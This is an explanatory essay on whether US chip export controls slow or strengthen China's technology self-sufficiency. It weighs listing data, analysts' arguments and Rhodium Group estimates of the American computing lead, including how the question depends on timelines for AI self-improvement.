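In September 2026, news outlets reported that US export controls had helped China get rid of its chokepoints. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* attributes this to a report, but the source is Morgan Stanley data that the *South China Morning Post* had written about. The bank's analysts judged which of the 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange for technology companies, between 2022 and 2026 worked on technologies that China has trouble importing.

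| Companies joining the Star Market | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share targeting a chokepoint | Under 10% | About 20% |
| Share contributing to self-sufficiency more broadly | 41% | About 60% |

Twenty-one of the companies that listed in 2026 targeted a chokepoint, 19 of them in semiconductors. These companies raised money to work on chokepoints, but their listings don't show that China has removed any. A company can go public years before it has a product that could replace ASML's or Synopsys's, and it may never have one.

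The data support the claim that investors are putting more money into substitutes. They are weaker evidence that the controls caused this, because Chinese regulators decide which companies may list and favour those in strategic industries. TechRadar suggests that China might no longer need American hardware even if the restrictions ended, but Chinese companies were still paying smugglers a large premium for Nvidia's chips.

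### Tighten the controls or outrun China?

Most analysts on both sides agree that export controls delay China. Charles Wessner of CSIS agrees but argues that controls cannot secure lasting American leadership. His *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) recommends a few targeted restrictions and sustained investment in American innovation. This recommendation follows from the moving-frontier argument, since a dependency renews itself only as long as the supplier stays ahead.

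Others think the United States loses its leverage by imposing the controls. The critic in CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead* calls them "clearly a self-inflicted wound" because they make China more independent of the American economy. Henry Farrell, who helped develop the theory of weaponized interdependence, argues more broadly in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026) that everyone becomes less secure when everyone tries to use chokepoints. The exchanges of rare-earth and chip controls since 2024 fit his description.

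Some analysts see the same leaks as a reason to tighten the controls. McGuire's *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) urged Congress to strengthen the controls on chipmaking tools. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) warns that China's older scanners can print millions of high-end processors in 2026, and recommends that the United States and its allies restrict both new purchases and upgrades. That estimate is consistent with Huawei's expected output, which would still be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, an expert named Sanders argues that controls still impose a large extra cost on China's AI development, despite smuggling, and that Washington could almost eliminate the smuggling if it chose to.

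Since 2025, American policy has often alerted China to its dependence on foreign technology without delaying its progress. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains that officials traditionally did not use export controls as bargaining chips and changed them only when the security risk changed. Washington has since traded away controls such as the one on design software. In the example, a control that lasts only weeks raises the yearly chance of replacement but is useful for almost no time.

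### What is a few years' delay worth?

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, traces much of the disagreement over controls to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Models already help with ordinary research tasks. They cannot yet build their successors without people, but they may be able to soon.

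Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls believe that full self-improvement could be months away and could give whoever gets there first a decisive lead. They want the United States to use its advantage in computing power now. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sees self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI progress and would rather keep China dependent on American chips. Both companies have a commercial interest in their position, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

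Delay can also help safety if American developers decide to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for speed limits on frontier development. Rhodium Group explains that, in this view, the United States can accept such limits only if China slows down too. A two-year delay in China would then allow more time for safety work, even if nobody gained a decisive lead.

At an invented replacement rate of 15% a year, a chokepoint in constant use gives an average of 2.6 years of control over the next three, or 86% of what a permanent chokepoint would give. Over the next 15 years, it gives an average of 6.1 years of control, or 41%. The risk of replacement is therefore a minor concern for someone who expects the decisive period to end by 2029, but a major one for someone who expects the competition to last decades.

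Rhodium Group has estimated how the American lead in computing power would change under two policies. The figures are the computing power installed in the United States divided by the total available to Chinese firms:

| American policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent computing power through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
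| Enforce tight controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Tight controls give a larger lead in every column. But Rhodium Group treats Chinese chip output as independent of American policy, while the erosion argument is that tight controls speed up its growth. If tightening turned slow growth into fast growth, the lead in 2030 would be about fivefold under either policy. The renting policy would also give the United States a new lever, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer's access in a day.

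Rhodium Group considers an inconsistent mix of the two policies most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. Even if tight controls sped up Chinese production that much, the American lead in 2027 would be 12 times rather than 7. The larger lead would matter a great deal if AI starts building its own successors around then, and much less if that takes another decade.
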